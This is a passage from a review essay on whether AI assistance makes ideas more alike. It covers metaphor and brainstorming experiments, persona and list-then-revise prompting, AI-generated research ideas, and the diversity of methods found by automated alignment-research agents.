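Dong and Yakura then had models play the participants, using each participant's real background. Claude Sonnet 4.6 produced the most varied of the main simulations, but even that was less varied than any of the human groups, including the one that had received AI ideas. By their measure, AI ideation moved the human pool roughly 30% of the way towards the Claude simulation, so most participants evidently did more than copy the typical suggestion.

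AI ideas still helped individual writers get higher ratings. A separate panel of 351 people rated the metaphors from 0 to 100 without knowing which had involved AI. AI ideation raised ratings for aptness and quality of explanation by three to four points for both native and non-native writers. It raised ratings for novelty and surprise by almost five points for native writers but did not significantly change them for non-native writers.

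### Kinds of help that may preserve variety

Using AI does not always make people's ideas more alike. *Who Thinks First?* (Su, Rimell and colleagues, 2026) cites two studies. In an experiment by Ashkinaze and colleagues, seeing many AI-generated examples made the pool of ideas more varied but did not significantly change individual creativity. In a study by Qin and colleagues, writers who developed ideas before getting a model's help had more original ideas than writers who could use it from the start.

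Su, Rimell and colleagues tested a chatbot designed to protect that first stage, with 398 people writing about the four-day working week. For one group, the chatbot would discuss the task but not write text until the essay contained a position and at least one argument for it. These participants spent more time writing and sent more prompts than people with an ordinary chatbot, but this does not by itself mean their essays were more varied.

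Some experiments also impose more AI help than people would choose. Dong and Yakura showed five metaphors to everyone in the ideation group, and Padmakumar and He required at least five requests per essay. These experiments may overstate the effect on people who use AI only when stuck, and could understate it for people who paste in the question and submit whatever comes back.

How the assistance is set up may also affect the diversity of ideas. *Human Thinking under Plural LLM Assistance* (Kumar, Vincentius and colleagues, 2026) compared people who wrote with no AI, with one general assistant or with two assistants with different roles. AI help improved the essays, and the two specialized assistants preserved more diversity of ideas than the single one. But the two assistants also used different models, so the added diversity may have come from the models, the roles or both.

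### Which uses change ideas

The evidence that AI narrows people's ideas is strongest when the model suggests something before the writer has settled on an idea. This evidence comes from stories that people wrote themselves and from metaphors too short to leave much room for style. Accepting a model's continuations probably narrows ideas too, because they add arguments as well as phrases, and the effect should grow as people accept more text.

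AI editing clearly makes style more uniform. Its effect on ideas is less certain, and probably depends on how much the model is allowed to change. A request to fix spelling leaves little room for new arguments, while an open request to improve an essay can lead the model to add a lesson or a counterargument, or to soften a strong opinion. The grammar-only revisions suggest that even a narrow instruction may not prevent such changes, so a writer who wants to keep an unusual idea can compare the edited version with the draft.

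There is good evidence that greater lexical variety can accompany less variety on other measures. The admissions study found this pattern at four universities and again in controlled experiments. The newer essays probably also share more ideas, but the evidence for this is only moderate because style can affect the scores. Readers could test it on a few hundred essays from before and after ChatGPT. Without knowing the dates, they would label the event each essay describes, the lesson the applicant draws and the stated cause of any change. If the effective number of these labels fell while vocabulary widened, style could no longer explain the result.

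## What brainstorming experiments show

Most studies of AI-assisted writing can't fully distinguish repeated ideas from repeated style. Brainstorming makes this easier, because participants submit short, separate ideas that a reader can sort. Some experiments compare people who use a model to people who don't. Others compare models working alone to people, and these give the clearest evidence so far that models repeat ideas as well as phrases.

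### People brainstorming with ChatGPT

Lee and Chung found that ChatGPT improved people's individual answers to everyday creative problems. In *ChatGPT decreases idea diversity in brainstorming* (2025), Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch reanalysed Lee and Chung's data to see how varied the answers were as a group. One task was to invent a toy using a brick and a fan. According to *New in Nature*, a summary from the researchers' own Mack Institute, 94% of the ChatGPT users' ideas overlapped with others, and nine people independently called their toy "Build-a-Breeze Castle". The ideas people had without ChatGPT were all unique. Across five experiments, diversity was significantly lower with ChatGPT in 37 of 45 statistical comparisons.

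The nine identical names are hard to dismiss, but the other figures depend more on the measure. It links ideas whose embeddings are more similar than a chosen cut-off and counts each linked group as one concept. Deng and colleagues applied it to 990 fitness ideas from people, with a cut-off of 0.8, and counted about 978 separate concepts. At that cut-off, even the two near-identical fruit suggestions would count as different, so the human toy ideas may have been less unique than they seemed. The 45 comparisons also came from only five experiments, so they are far from independent.

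*Homogenization Effects of Large Language Models on Human Creative Ideation* (Anderson, Shah and Kreminski, 2024) used both embeddings and human coders to analyse ideas from 33 people. Each participant brainstormed on four questions, such as how to make a stuffed toy more fun and what would happen if gravity became very weak. They used ChatGPT for two questions and Oblique Strategies, a deck of cards with cryptic advice such as "Turn it upside down", for the other two. They had eight minutes per question and were told to find ideas that nobody else would think of.

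People's ideas were closer to the average embedding of everyone's ideas when they used ChatGPT than when they used the cards (a distance of 0.24 compared with 0.28, $p=0.038$). But the distance from the average of the same person's other ideas was about the same with ChatGPT as with the cards (0.65 and 0.66). This suggests that ChatGPT gave different people similar ideas without narrowing any one person's list. Users could notice and avoid repetition in their own lists, but they couldn't see the ideas ChatGPT gave other people.

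The human coding gives less support. Coders who didn't know which tool a person had used sorted the ideas into 181 categories. Each person covered 27% more categories with ChatGPT, partly because they also gave about 15% more ideas. With ChatGPT, people averaged 0.74 ideas that nobody else had, compared with 0.97 with the cards, but the difference was not significant ($p=0.11$). The difference almost disappeared when the researchers also counted categories that fewer than 5% of participants had used.

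With 33 people, the study could easily have missed a real difference in unique ideas. The embeddings are not clearly a better guide, since they reproduced the coders' categories only 59% of the time, compared with 3% for random assignment. A more direct test would compare how evenly the two pools of ideas are spread over the 181 categories. The study also had no group working without a tool, so the cards may have made ideas more varied, rather than ChatGPT making them less varied.

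### High-quality ideas that repeat each other

Terwiesch and colleagues found that the repeated ideas were good, which makes the repetition matter more because people are less likely to discard them. They compared 200 of the students' product ideas with 200 from GPT-4, which wrote half of its ideas after seeing six successful examples. College-age raters said how likely they were to buy each product, with about 20 ratings per idea.

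The average purchase probability was 40% for the students' ideas, 46% for GPT-4's and 49% for GPT-4's when it was given examples. GPT-4 produced 35 of the 40 best ideas. Raters found its ideas only slightly less novel (36–37% of the maximum score, compared with 41% for the students). But GPT-4's ideas were more alike, with an average similarity between two ideas of 0.41 to 0.43, compared with 0.22 for the students. GPT-4 would therefore be the better source for someone choosing a single product, but its ideas might be too similar for someone assembling a portfolio of 50.

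Some of the variety GPT-4 lacked was not very valuable. The further a student's idea was from GPT-4's closest idea, the fewer people wanted to buy it, with purchase probability about three percentage points lower for each extra 0.1 of cosine distance. But the students and GPT-4 produced the same number of ideas that were above the median for both novelty and purchase intent.

To see whether the loss of diversity was general, Terwiesch and colleagues added data from three earlier studies. The tasks included finding unusual uses for objects, imagining the consequences of strange events and proposing businesses that reuse materials. In all five resulting datasets, the models' ideas were more alike than people's. Average similarity was 0.09 higher for the models, with a 95% interval from 0.04 to 0.14, but the gap varied widely. For unusual uses, similarity was 0.17 for people and 0.19 for GPT-3,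 while in one of the business tasks it was 0.25 for people and as high as 0.64 for GPT-4, depending on the prompt.

The team also measured each idea's similarity to the average of the others, and the average link length in a minimum spanning tree, the shortest set of links that connects all the ideas in a pool. Both measures showed significantly less diversity for the models in every comparison. But both still use embeddings, so they can share the same errors.

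Other work addresses one source of error, the structure and style of the answers. *We're Different, We're the Same* (Wenger and Kenett, 2025) compared many models with people on standard creativity tasks. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026) reports that the models' answers were substantially more alike than people's, even after Wenger and Kenett controlled for structure. Terwiesch and colleagues' work, which rewrote product ideas in one style, supports the same conclusion. Ruling out the other errors of embeddings requires labels.

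### Similar starting points

Deng and colleagues tested people and a model under unusually similar conditions. Ninety-nine people and 99 separate GPT-4o sessions each proposed ten fitness products, one at a time, with their earlier ideas in view. When each idea was given three category labels, the people's ideas covered more than twice as many combinations of labels as the model's, so the gap in diversity doesn't depend on embeddings.

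The researchers explain the gap with two ideas from psychology. The first is knowledge partitioning, in which different people know different things. A birdwatcher might propose a hiking app that follows migrating birds, while a software engineer who dislikes exercise might turn workouts into a game. Separate sessions of a model lack these differences because they all draw on the same distribution, learned from millions of people's writing. The second is fixation, in which a person's early ideas constrain later ones. If the first idea is a device that tracks progress, the next several may also be tracking devices.

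To measure partitioning, Deng and colleagues looked only at first ideas, which no earlier idea could have influenced. To measure fixation, they calculated how many new categories each further idea added. People and GPT-4o both added 1.02 categories per idea, out of a possible 3. Since every first idea has three categories, ten ideas from one person or session cover about $3+9\times1.02$, or 12 categories. The last column below uses this approximation.

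| | Categories in ten first ideas from separate people or sessions | Categories in ten ideas from one person or session |
|---|---|---|
| People | 14.3 | about 12 |
| GPT-4o | 8.7 | about 12 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 9.1 | about 11 |
| GPT-5.6 | 4.2 | about 12 |

Ten people giving one idea each produce more variety than one person giving ten, but the models produce more variety when asked for ten ideas in one session than for one idea in each of ten sessions. GPT-5.6 is the extreme case. Almost every session began with the same kind of product, and the first ideas from ten sessions covered barely more than four categories, when the minimum possible is three.

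The evidence is therefore strong for partitioning but weaker for fixation. A low rate of new categories doesn't show that early ideas caused the later ones to be similar, since someone who knew about few kinds of fitness product would have the same rate. In the unprompted models, seeing earlier ideas seems on balance to have increased variety, since one long session covered more categories than ten separate openings. A better test of fixation would replace a session's early ideas with those from another session and check whether the later ideas changed to match.

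Deng and colleagues suggest that similar starting points are a growing problem as models advance. GPT-5.6 fits that pattern, but Gemini 3.1 Pro's first ideas were slightly more varied than GPT-4o's. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), which uses 25 measures of content and form, offers some wider support. It reports that between 2024 and 2026 each model's outputs became more alike, but different models did not become more similar to one another. Terwiesch and colleagues, by contrast, found that most later models gave more varied ideas than the original GPT-4. However, they used lists of 100 ideas, and a model can get better at varying a list while its first suggestion becomes more predictable.

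### How much the measure changes the gap

Deng and colleagues compared five measures on the same pools of ten ideas, each pool drawn from ten people or ten GPT-4o sessions. The standardized gap is the difference between the average human and model scores, divided by the typical variation in scores between pools.

| Measure | People | GPT-4o | Reduction | Standardized gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Categories covered | 26.3 | 18.8 | 29% | 6.8 |
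| Combinations of categories | 59.2 | 39.5 | 33% | 5.0 |
| Labels on which two ideas differ, out of 3 | 2.40 | 2.05 | 15% | 6.6 |
| Unique concepts, from linked embeddings | 99.3% | 86.4% | 13% | 4.6 |
| Distance from the average embedding, times 100 | 11.5 | 7.0 | 39% | 16.4 |

The standardized gap in the last row is 2.4 to 3.3 times as large as the three gaps from category labels. But the other embedding measure gives a smaller gap than any category measure, so the researchers' warning that embeddings exaggerate the gap doesn't hold for every embedding measure.

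The distance from the average embedding fell by 39%, not much more than the 33% fall in combinations. Although the two falls are similar, the standardized gap for distance is so large mainly because that score hardly changes from one pool to the next. Deng and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix that the comparison doesn't establish a single true gap.

The measured gap also depends on pool size. With all 990 ideas in each pool, the share of unique concepts was 98.8% for people and 47.8% for GPT-4o, a reduction of 52% instead of 13%. The default model had the least diverse pool on every measure, including in the repetitions with Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6. That ranking is much more reliable than any estimate of the size of the gap between the model and people.

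### Giving each session a different starting point

If sessions repeat each other because they start from the same place, different starting points should help. One way to vary them is to assign each session a persona, a description of someone whose perspective the model should adopt. Deng and colleagues tried two kinds. The "creative" personas were 99 well-known figures, mostly from the fitness business, such as the founder of Lululemon. The "ordinary" personas were 99 random descriptions from a public dataset, including a retired politician who had campaigned for library funding and a college student who enjoys Zumba.

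The creative personas raised GPT-4o's total from 89 combinations to 164, and the ordinary ones raised it to 208, matching the human total. The researchers had predicted this order. Fitness entrepreneurs often appear together in the model's training text, so these personas may lead it to similar ideas, while a retired politician and a Zumba student have little in common. The persona's creativity shouldn't matter. The ordinary personas' advantage was smaller with GPT-5.6, and the creative ones had a slightly higher average number of differing labels.

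Personas had a drawback. With an ordinary persona, GPT-4o added only 0.88 new categories per idea, so ideas within each session became less varied even as the sessions differed more from each other. To counter this, the researchers used what they call chain-of-thought prompting. The prompt asks for ten short titles, tells the model to make them bolder and more different from each other, and then asks for full ideas. Another group of people followed a similar procedure. After exclusions, 83 of them remained, and the researchers compared all conditions at that sample size.

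| 83 people or sessions, ten ideas each | Combinations of categories | New categories per idea |
|---|---|---|
| People | 196 | 1.02 |
| People, list then revise | 184 | 1.04 |
| GPT-4o | 85 | 1.02 |
| GPT-4o, list then revise | 152 | 1.35 |
| GPT-4o, ordinary personas | 190 | 0.88 |
| GPT-4o, ordinary personas, list then revise | 240 | 1.07 |

Ideas generated with the combined prompt covered 22% more combinations of categories than people's ideas did. The newer models also outdid people with this prompt. In the full samples, GPT-5.6 covered 263 combinations and Gemini 3.1 Pro covered 274, compared with 208 for people. Revising a list didn't help the people, perhaps because it is hard to abandon a line of thought on request.

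It is less clear that the revision caused the model's gain, because the list-then-revise prompt also had GPT-4o produce all ten ideas at once instead of one at a time. When the researchers kept the original one-at-a-time ideas and added only the revision, the total number of combinations for ordinary personas rose from 190 to 203, and the increase wasn't significant in smaller groups of ten sessions. Most of the gain therefore seems to come from planning the ideas together as short titles. The study also didn't test whether the extra ideas were any good, and a product that nobody would use can still add a combination.

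The choice of personas also mattered in other experiments. Terwiesch and colleagues gave GPT-4o sets of personas that ranged from near-identical business students to outlandish characters such as a colonist on Mars. Without personas, the model's ideas had a mean pairwise distance of 0.68. The near-identical students raised this to only about 0.69, while a varied set of students raised it to 0.76, close to the human score of 0.77. So nearly all of the gain came from the differences between personas. The outlandish characters did worse than the varied students because their ideas were far from the human ones but clustered together.

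Adding a persona to a prompt can reduce the variety of ideas. In the business data that Terwiesch and colleagues reanalysed, GPT-4's ideas were more alike with a random persona than with no special prompt in all four comparisons. In one, the average similarity rose from 0.47 to 0.56. Managers who add personas should check whether the first ideas from different sessions have become more varied.

Varied starting points may also make the work of people who use a model's ideas more diverse. Wan and Kalman (2025), in *Diverse AI Personas Can Mitigate the Homogenization Effect in Human-AI Collaborative Ideation*, repeated Doshi and Hauser's short-story experiment with plots from ten AI personas. In the original experiment, access to AI plots made people's stories about 9% to 11% more similar. With the varied plots, the stories were as diverse as those people wrote without AI.

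That result supports the view that the earlier convergence came from giving everyone similar suggestions. It doesn't establish that the personas made the plots more varied, because the new plots came from GPT-4o in lists of 31, whereas the single-prompt plots that Wan and Kalman used for comparison came from 30 separate runs of GPT-4. Lists alone can increase variety considerably. The story comparison also relied on embeddings, so a count of the different plots participants wrote would be useful.

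### Constraints, bolder ideas and mixed models

Besides personas, Terwiesch and colleagues tested random design constraints, such as requiring the product to fold flat to fit in an envelope. These raised GPT-4o's diversity from 0.68 to 0.74. Extreme but physically possible constraints, such as having to fit inside a walnut shell, raised it further, while impossible ones, such as being made of solidified moonlight, did not produce this extra gain. Placing a random Shakespeare sonnet before the request had almost no effect (0.69), so prompts need to differ in ways the model can use to develop ideas.

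Asking for bolder ideas without asking for different ones reduced diversity. The researchers had GPT-4o revise 100 of its own ideas twice, making each one bolder each time. Diversity fell to 0.58, and many of the products gained a scent. The model apparently made ideas bolder in similar ways. An instruction to make ideas more different from each other, as in the list-then-revise prompt, at least requires the model to compare them.

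Diversity was higher, at 0.74, when GPT-4o was given a student's idea and proposed another solution to the same problem. The students supplied the framings and the model supplied new mechanisms within them, but the score doesn't show how much of the variety came from each. In Knowledge at Wharton's *Does AI Limit Our Creativity*, Meincke similarly recommends that teams start with human ideas and then try several models.

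Mixing models is probably the easiest of these methods. A pool with 25 ideas each from GPT-4 Turbo, Gemini Pro 2.0, DeepSeek R1 and Claude Sonnet 3.5 scored 0.763, not significantly below the students' 0.773. The individual models scored between 0.68 and 0.76. These figures imply that two ideas from different models were on average about 0.77 apart, almost exactly as far apart as two students' ideas.

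This seems to conflict with Artificial Hivemind, which found that different models give very similar answers. But those models each answered a question from scratch, while these product ideas came from lists of 100, which require a model to go beyond its most likely suggestions. Mixing models may help much less when each contributes only its first idea.

### Why personas fell short for metaphors

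In Dong and Yakura's metaphor experiment, models that were asked to play the participants and given their real backgrounds were still less varied than any human group. Deng and colleagues' models were as varied as people when given ordinary personas, and more varied when given the combined prompt. The two studies used different tasks and measured diversity differently. Dong and Yakura used each metaphor's similarity to the average embedding of the others, though Deng and colleagues also report nearly the same measure for their fitness products.

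| All 990 ideas per condition | GPT-4o | With ordinary personas | With personas, list then revise | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combinations of categories | 89 | 208 | 264 | 208 |
| Distance from the average embedding, times 100 | 6.9 | 8.5 | 10.1 | 11.6 |

By the embedding measure, ordinary personas closed only about a third of the gap for fitness products, and the combined prompt closed about two thirds. Neither Gemini 3.1 Pro nor GPT-5.6 reached the human score. If Deng and colleagues had used only this measure, they would have reported the same failure that Dong and Yakura did. The choice of measure can therefore explain the apparent contradiction, even if metaphors and products don't differ.

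It is harder to say which measure is right. Varied phrasing can inflate the embedding score for people's ideas, but sorting ideas into 28 categories is also crude. Two fitness apps for beginners could get the same three labels and work in entirely different ways. If people's ideas vary more than a model's within each combination of labels, the category count would not show it.

The task may still matter, because the metaphors described people's own experiences. A real participant can remember the teacher and the room from a boring class, while a model has only a short description of the person and has to invent the rest, probably in a typical way. Thinking of a fitness product depends less on memory, and a persona's job or hobby can suggest one directly.

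Labelling the metaphors would distinguish between these explanations. Readers who don't know which metaphors came from people could record what each one compares the experience to and why, then count the different combinations for people and for the simulated participants. If the simulated participants produced as many as people did, the earlier result would be mainly due to the measure. If they still produced fewer, the next step would be to try the list-then-revise prompt on metaphors, since Dong and Yakura's simulations relied on backgrounds alone.

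## How varied AI-generated research ideas are

Research ideas have to build on earlier work, whereas ideas for fitness products and metaphors need little background. One way to find good research ideas is to have a model generate many and keep the best. Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024), in *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, tried this with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The model wrote 4,000 short proposals on each of seven topics in prompting research, such as reducing bias or getting a model to state its uncertainty accurately. The prompt listed the titles of all earlier ideas and told the model not to repeat them. After the researchers removed duplicates, only about 200 ideas per topic (5%) remained.

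### How the threshold shaped the count

An idea counted as a duplicate if its MiniLM embedding had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with any earlier idea on the topic. The team chose 0.8 after looking at pairs, and they published three randomly chosen ideas with their closest matches:

| Idea | Closest match | Similarity | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow or widen a confidence interval step by step | State confidence at checkpoints while reasoning | 0.70 | different |
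| "Quantum superposition": give several answers, each with a confidence score | "Quantum superposition": give several interpretations, each with a weight | 0.77 | different |
| "Fractal" decomposition: split the question repeatedly and rate confidence in each part | "Fractal" decomposition: much the same | 0.81 | duplicate |

The two proposals in the second pair arguably share a mechanism, since both measure uncertainty by how much several answers vary. If the threshold missed many such pairs, the model produced fewer than 200 distinct approaches.

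The rule can also make the opposite error of removing ideas that are different. This error can be much larger, because a single accidental match among thousands is enough to remove an idea. Suppose all 4,000 ideas were different, but 0.5% of pairs scored above 0.8 because they shared a topic and a template. If these matches were independent, the 100th idea would have a 61% chance of being kept, and the 1,000th less than 1%. About 200 ideas would remain, the same number that Si and colleagues found, and the count would level off in the same way. A false-match rate of 0.5% is plausible. Schaeffer and colleagues found that 20% of pairs expressing different ideas scored above 0.8, though they used a different encoder and much shorter texts.

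The three examples also fit poorly with the 5% figure. If 95% of ideas had an earlier match above 0.8, a random sample of three would include two ideas without such a match less than 1% of the time. The examples may come from a smaller batch, or their topic may have had fewer repeats than the others. Claude clearly returned to similar proposals even when told not to, and even borrowed the same physics again, but 5% is not a reliable estimate of the share of ideas that were distinct.

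Despite the repetition, experts in blind reviews rated the top-ranked AI ideas highly, scoring them 5.6 out of 10 for novelty, compared with 4.9 for ideas by human researchers.

### The kinds of idea models overproduce

Chen and colleagues avoided the threshold by labelling ideas. They started from 11,683 published papers, about half from three leading machine-learning conferences and half from *Nature Communications*, a journal that covers all the natural sciences. For each paper, a language model extracted the core idea and rewrote it as a motivation and a method. It also picked out the earlier works that had most directly shaped the idea, about six per paper. Nine models then proposed one new idea from the titles and abstracts of each set of earlier works. GPT-5.4-mini gave every idea, human or AI, one of seven labels for the gap the idea addressed and one of seven for its method.

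The published ideas were spread almost evenly over the labels, with a normalized entropy (evenness) of 0.926 for gaps and 0.920 for methods. The models' ideas were less even, scoring between 0.550 and 0.758 for gaps and between 0.723 and 0.879 for methods. The effective number of gap types, meaning the number of equally common types that would give the same entropy, was about six out of seven for the published ideas and between 2.9 and 4.4 for the models' ideas. For methods, it was again about six for the published ideas and between 4.1 and 5.5 for the models' ideas.

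Most of the difference came from proposals to connect existing research. Only 12.1% of the published papers presented their gap as a failure to link separate literatures, methods or kinds of evidence, compared with 47.1% to 64.2% of the models' ideas. Synthesis was the main method in 5.1% of the papers and 22.5% to 38.7% of the models' ideas.

The team also had a model reduce each idea to one sentence and looked at the main verb. For two of the models, Qwen3-8B and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the verb was "integrate" in 34.2% of cases, compared with 2.4% for the papers. The ideas in the papers more often involved replacing something (9.1%, compared with 0.9% for the models). In the canteen, a proposal to integrate might link the booking system to the tray scales, while a proposal to replace might swap the buffet for table service.

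Better-written ideas were not necessarily more varied. GPT-5.4-mini rated Claude Sonnet 4.6's proposals as slightly more specific and less formulaic than the published ideas, yet nearly half of them proposed to connect separate lines of work. Reasoning before answering raised the share of such proposals from 49.7% to 71.1% for Qwen3-8B and from 52.2% to 59.1% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Wang and colleagues also found that reasoning made four other models' ideas slightly less diverse on average, though it improved their quality.

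The prompt described the model as skilled at "synthesizing ideas", but this does not seem to fully explain the preference. When Chen and colleagues used a more neutral wording, the share of connecting proposals fell to 44.9% for Qwen3-8B but rose to 54.5% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Replacing the abstracts with summaries of the full papers raised the share for both models.

However, in every version the model received several papers and had to propose one idea based on them, which encourages it to connect them. The human authors did not do this task, because the sets were reconstructed from their finished papers. The prompt used to extract their ideas also included a question about how each paper departed from earlier work, which could make the published ideas look less like combinations. The study is therefore strong evidence that models overuse connection when they work from a few abstracts,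 but weaker evidence that they propose it four or five times as often as people would.

The models also gave only one idea per set. In Deng and colleagues' fitness experiment, the first ideas from separate sessions repeated each other most, so asking for ten ideas per set might produce a wider range.

### Published papers as a human baseline

Researchers publish a paper after dropping weaker ideas, checking that nobody else has done the work and satisfying referees who look for something new. Published papers also come from thousands of research groups with different equipment, data and training. Comparing them with one model's first attempts may therefore overstate how varied people's ideas are. Researchers given ten minutes with the same six abstracts might also propose integrating them.

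Chen and colleagues' results for the two halves of their collection suggest how much the choice of papers matters. The table converts their entropies to effective numbers of types, out of seven.

| | Published papers | Nine models |
|---|---|---|
| Machine learning, gaps | 6.4 | 2.1–3.9 |
| Machine learning, methods | 6.6 | 3.5–5.7 |
| *Nature Communications*, gaps | 5.0 | 2.8–4.1 |
| *Nature Communications*, methods | 4.7 | 3.0–4.2 |

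For methods in *Nature Communications*, the papers were only half a type more varied than the most varied model. The selection of papers can evidently reduce the variety measured for people as well as increase it, for example if a journal prefers certain kinds of contribution. But the papers were more varied than every model in all four comparisons, so the choice of papers affects the size of the gap more than its direction.

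Tang and Yang (2026), in *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration*, also used published papers. They generated 219,655 ideas in 155 research areas, each from five related papers, and measured the average distance between embeddings. The AI ideas were 7.5% less spread out than the papers they were based on. The design may explain part of this difference, because an idea that draws on five papers will tend to lie near their average, and averages vary less than single papers do.

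Only 10.5% of the AI ideas were labeled as asking a research question absent from the five starting papers, while 90.4% were labeled as introducing a new method. The agents apparently mostly kept the existing questions and changed the methods. Much human research may do the same, but the count covers only AI ideas.

Zhong and colleagues tested something close to the objection about dispersed authors. They scored each document by the share of its content (problem, motivation, approach and so on) that appeared in none of its most similar peers, with rarer matches counting for more. Papers published in 2026 scored between 84% and 88% in the four fields studied. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite scored 13% to 19% when each session was given only the field, and 52% to 63% when each session also had its own topic and access to proposals from earlier rounds. With the same additions, Claude Haiku 4.5 scored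 between 65% and 81%. Much of the apparent human advantage may therefore come from researchers starting with different topics, which a prompt can partly reproduce.

Zhong and colleagues had experts rate AI-generated proposals and human papers without knowing which were which, and the proposals that matched no human paper received the lowest ratings. This suggests that most of them were weak ideas rather than good directions that nobody had pursued. Experts can undervalue unfamiliar ideas, though, so a few of these proposals may still be good.

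The fairest baseline would be unpublished ideas that people wrote for the same brief. Si and colleagues collected 49 of these from researchers, 37 of whom thought of their idea during the study. On average, the researchers placed their idea in the top 43% of their own past ideas, so the sample was not limited to their best ideas. A language model then rewrote the human and AI ideas in one style, and experts could not tell them apart better than chance. This procedure removes publication bias and most differences in style, but 49 ideas on seven topics are too few to measure diversity. A larger study could give several hundred researchers the sets of abstracts from Chen and colleagues and label the ideas they propose.

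### What the model reads

Another way to vary the starting point is to give each session different papers. Wang and colleagues had ten open-weight models (whose trained parameters anyone can download) write 45,000 ideas on 15 machine-learning topics. They chose the papers using five methods, each of which produced ten sets of eight papers per topic. The main results come from the four models released in 2025.

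The papers narrowed the ideas within each set but usually widened the range across sets. The exception was a method that chose papers by following chains of citations. Its sets resembled each other more than those from the other methods did, and it left overall diversity almost unchanged.

To find out why ideas from the same set of papers were so similar, the researchers removed one paper at a time and measured how much the model's predictions for the same text changed. In 79.3% of ideas, only one or two of the eight papers ranked as the most influential for any of the four parts of the proposal (motivation, core idea, approach and validation). Two ideas from the same set had the same most influential paper for a given part about 40% of the time, compared with 12.5% expected by chance. Groups of ideas that relied on more varied papers were more diverse (correlation of 0.70).

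A paper's position also affected its influence. Even after the researchers shuffled the papers, the first one received 21.7% to 34.5% of the total influence, compared with an equal share of 12.5%. Changing the order between runs might therefore add some variety, though the study did not test this.

The benefit of retrieval may not last as models change. Averaged over all five methods, retrieved papers raised the overall diversity of the 2025 models' ideas by 0.015 in cosine distance but lowered that of their 2026 successors' ideas by the same amount. The newer models' ideas were already more varied without papers, so there was less to gain. However, three of the five methods still increased diversity by 5% to 27% in three proprietary models from the 2026 tests.

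Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their embedding scores may not reflect differences in approach. A model given papers on robots and then papers on proteins will write about different topics, even if it proposes integrating two existing methods both times. Chen and colleagues' models read 11,683 different sets of papers and still made the same kind of proposal about half the time. Varying the literature clearly changes the topics of the ideas, but there is much less evidence that it changes their approaches. Labelling the 45,000 ideas by gap and method would test this directly.

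Shahhosseini and colleagues warn of a related risk, that heavy reliance on retrieved papers can pull ideas towards areas that already have many publications.

### AI use and the range of topics in science

In *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (2024, published in *Nature* in 2026), Hao, Xu and colleagues studied what scientists published rather than what models proposed. They trained a language model to recognize AI methods in titles and abstracts, then applied it to 41.3 million natural-science papers from 1980 to 2025. It identified 310,957 papers (0.75%) that used AI.

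The team then embedded batches of papers and measured the width of the region each batch covered. AI papers covered regions 4.63% narrower than those covered by other papers. The difference appeared in all six disciplines studied and in more than 70% of over 200 subfields. Papers that cited the same AI paper were also 22% less likely to cite each other than papers that cited the same non-AI paper. The researchers interpret this as a sign that scientists working on a topic interact less.

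The abstract describes this as AI adoption shrinking the range of topics that scientists study. The comparison supports only the claim that papers using AI are more concentrated in topic than papers that don't. Adding these papers to the literature doesn't make the rest of it less varied, so science as a whole would narrow only if the scientists using AI would otherwise have chosen more varied topics.

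Hao and colleagues say they cannot fully establish cause and effect. They found that AI use was concentrated in areas with plenty of data, so the scientists who could use it may simply have been those already working in those areas. Shared terms such as "neural network" could also bring the embeddings of AI papers closer together.

The study is also only indirectly relevant to AI-generated ideas. It excludes computer science and mathematics, and most of the AI in it analysed data. Common methods included support vector machines, which sort data into classes, and networks for processing images. The team found a similar pattern in the period since ChatGPT's release but calls that analysis preliminary.

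*Does artificial intelligence advance science?* (2026) reports that research using AI tends to be more novel and receive more citations. The range of topics across papers could still be narrower, since novelty describes individual papers.

Unlike these correlations, experiments can establish causes. Wang and colleagues' study kept the models and instructions the same while changing the papers, so the papers caused the change in diversity. But such experiments measure proposals before researchers choose among them, and a scientist who sees ten plans to integrate two methods may well discard them all. To find out whether AI-generated ideas narrow a field, someone would need to give an ideation tool to randomly chosen researchers and compare their later publications with those of researchers who did not get it.

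## Diversity in automated safety research

A scientist reviewing AI-generated proposals can discard the repetitive ones, but often nobody does this when AI agents also run the experiments. An automated alignment researcher (AAR) is an AI agent that proposes an experiment on an AI safety problem, runs it and uses the result to choose the next one. It usually works alongside several copies of the same model. If the copies favour the same few approaches, they can submit hundreds of methods to a leaderboard and still leave most of the problem unexplored.

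### Nine agents on one problem

*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, April 2026) describes nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 working on weak-to-strong supervision, the problem of training a strong model when the only available teacher is a weaker one. People may face this problem when they supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. Wen, Qiu and colleagues scored each method by the share of the performance gap it recovered. A score of 0 means the strong model did no better than its teacher, and 1 means it did as well as it would have if trained on correct answers.

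Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and recovered 23% of the gap. The nine agents, which shared their findings and code on a forum, recovered 97% in five days for about $18,000.

Each of these agents started with a different research direction. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a shorter account of the study, calls the directions intentionally ambiguous. One agent was to use interpretability tools, which examine a model's internal workings, and another was to think about reweighting the training data. A second team of nine agents had no directions. They soon settled on similar ideas and recovered almost three times as much of the gap as the humans did, or a little under 69%.

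To track the variety of ideas, Claude sorted them into eleven method families, such as self-training, data filtering and curriculum (the order in which a model sees its training examples). At each step, the researchers calculated the category entropy across the agents still working. Entropy fell quickly in the team without directions, where most agents chose self-training or a few other families, but stayed high in the team with directions.

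The starting directions would have produced some of that entropy regardless of what the agents did next, so its persistence is more informative. Entropy can also fall simply because agents finish and fewer remain. Nine agents in nine families give 3.17 bits, while five agents in five families give 2.32.

It is also unclear whether variety caused the better score. A suggestion to look inside the model gives an agent useful information as well as steering it away from what other agents are trying. Giving every agent the complete list of directions would help separate these effects. If that team scored as well as the team whose directions were divided among agents, the information would be the more likely explanation.

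The team's development trials suggest that the form of guidance matters, though the team did not validate them at full scale. When Claude wrote a large pool of specific ideas in advance, the pool was heavily skewed towards self-training and the agents did much worse. Extra rounds of sampling and debate reduced the skew but did not remove it. Prescribing a fixed workflow also hurt performance.

Variety did not guarantee that the methods would work in other settings. The best method recovered 94% of the gap on mathematics and 47% on coding, while the second best recovered 75% on mathematics and made coding performance worse. When the researchers tried one of the top ideas in Anthropic's production training, the improvement was within the noise.

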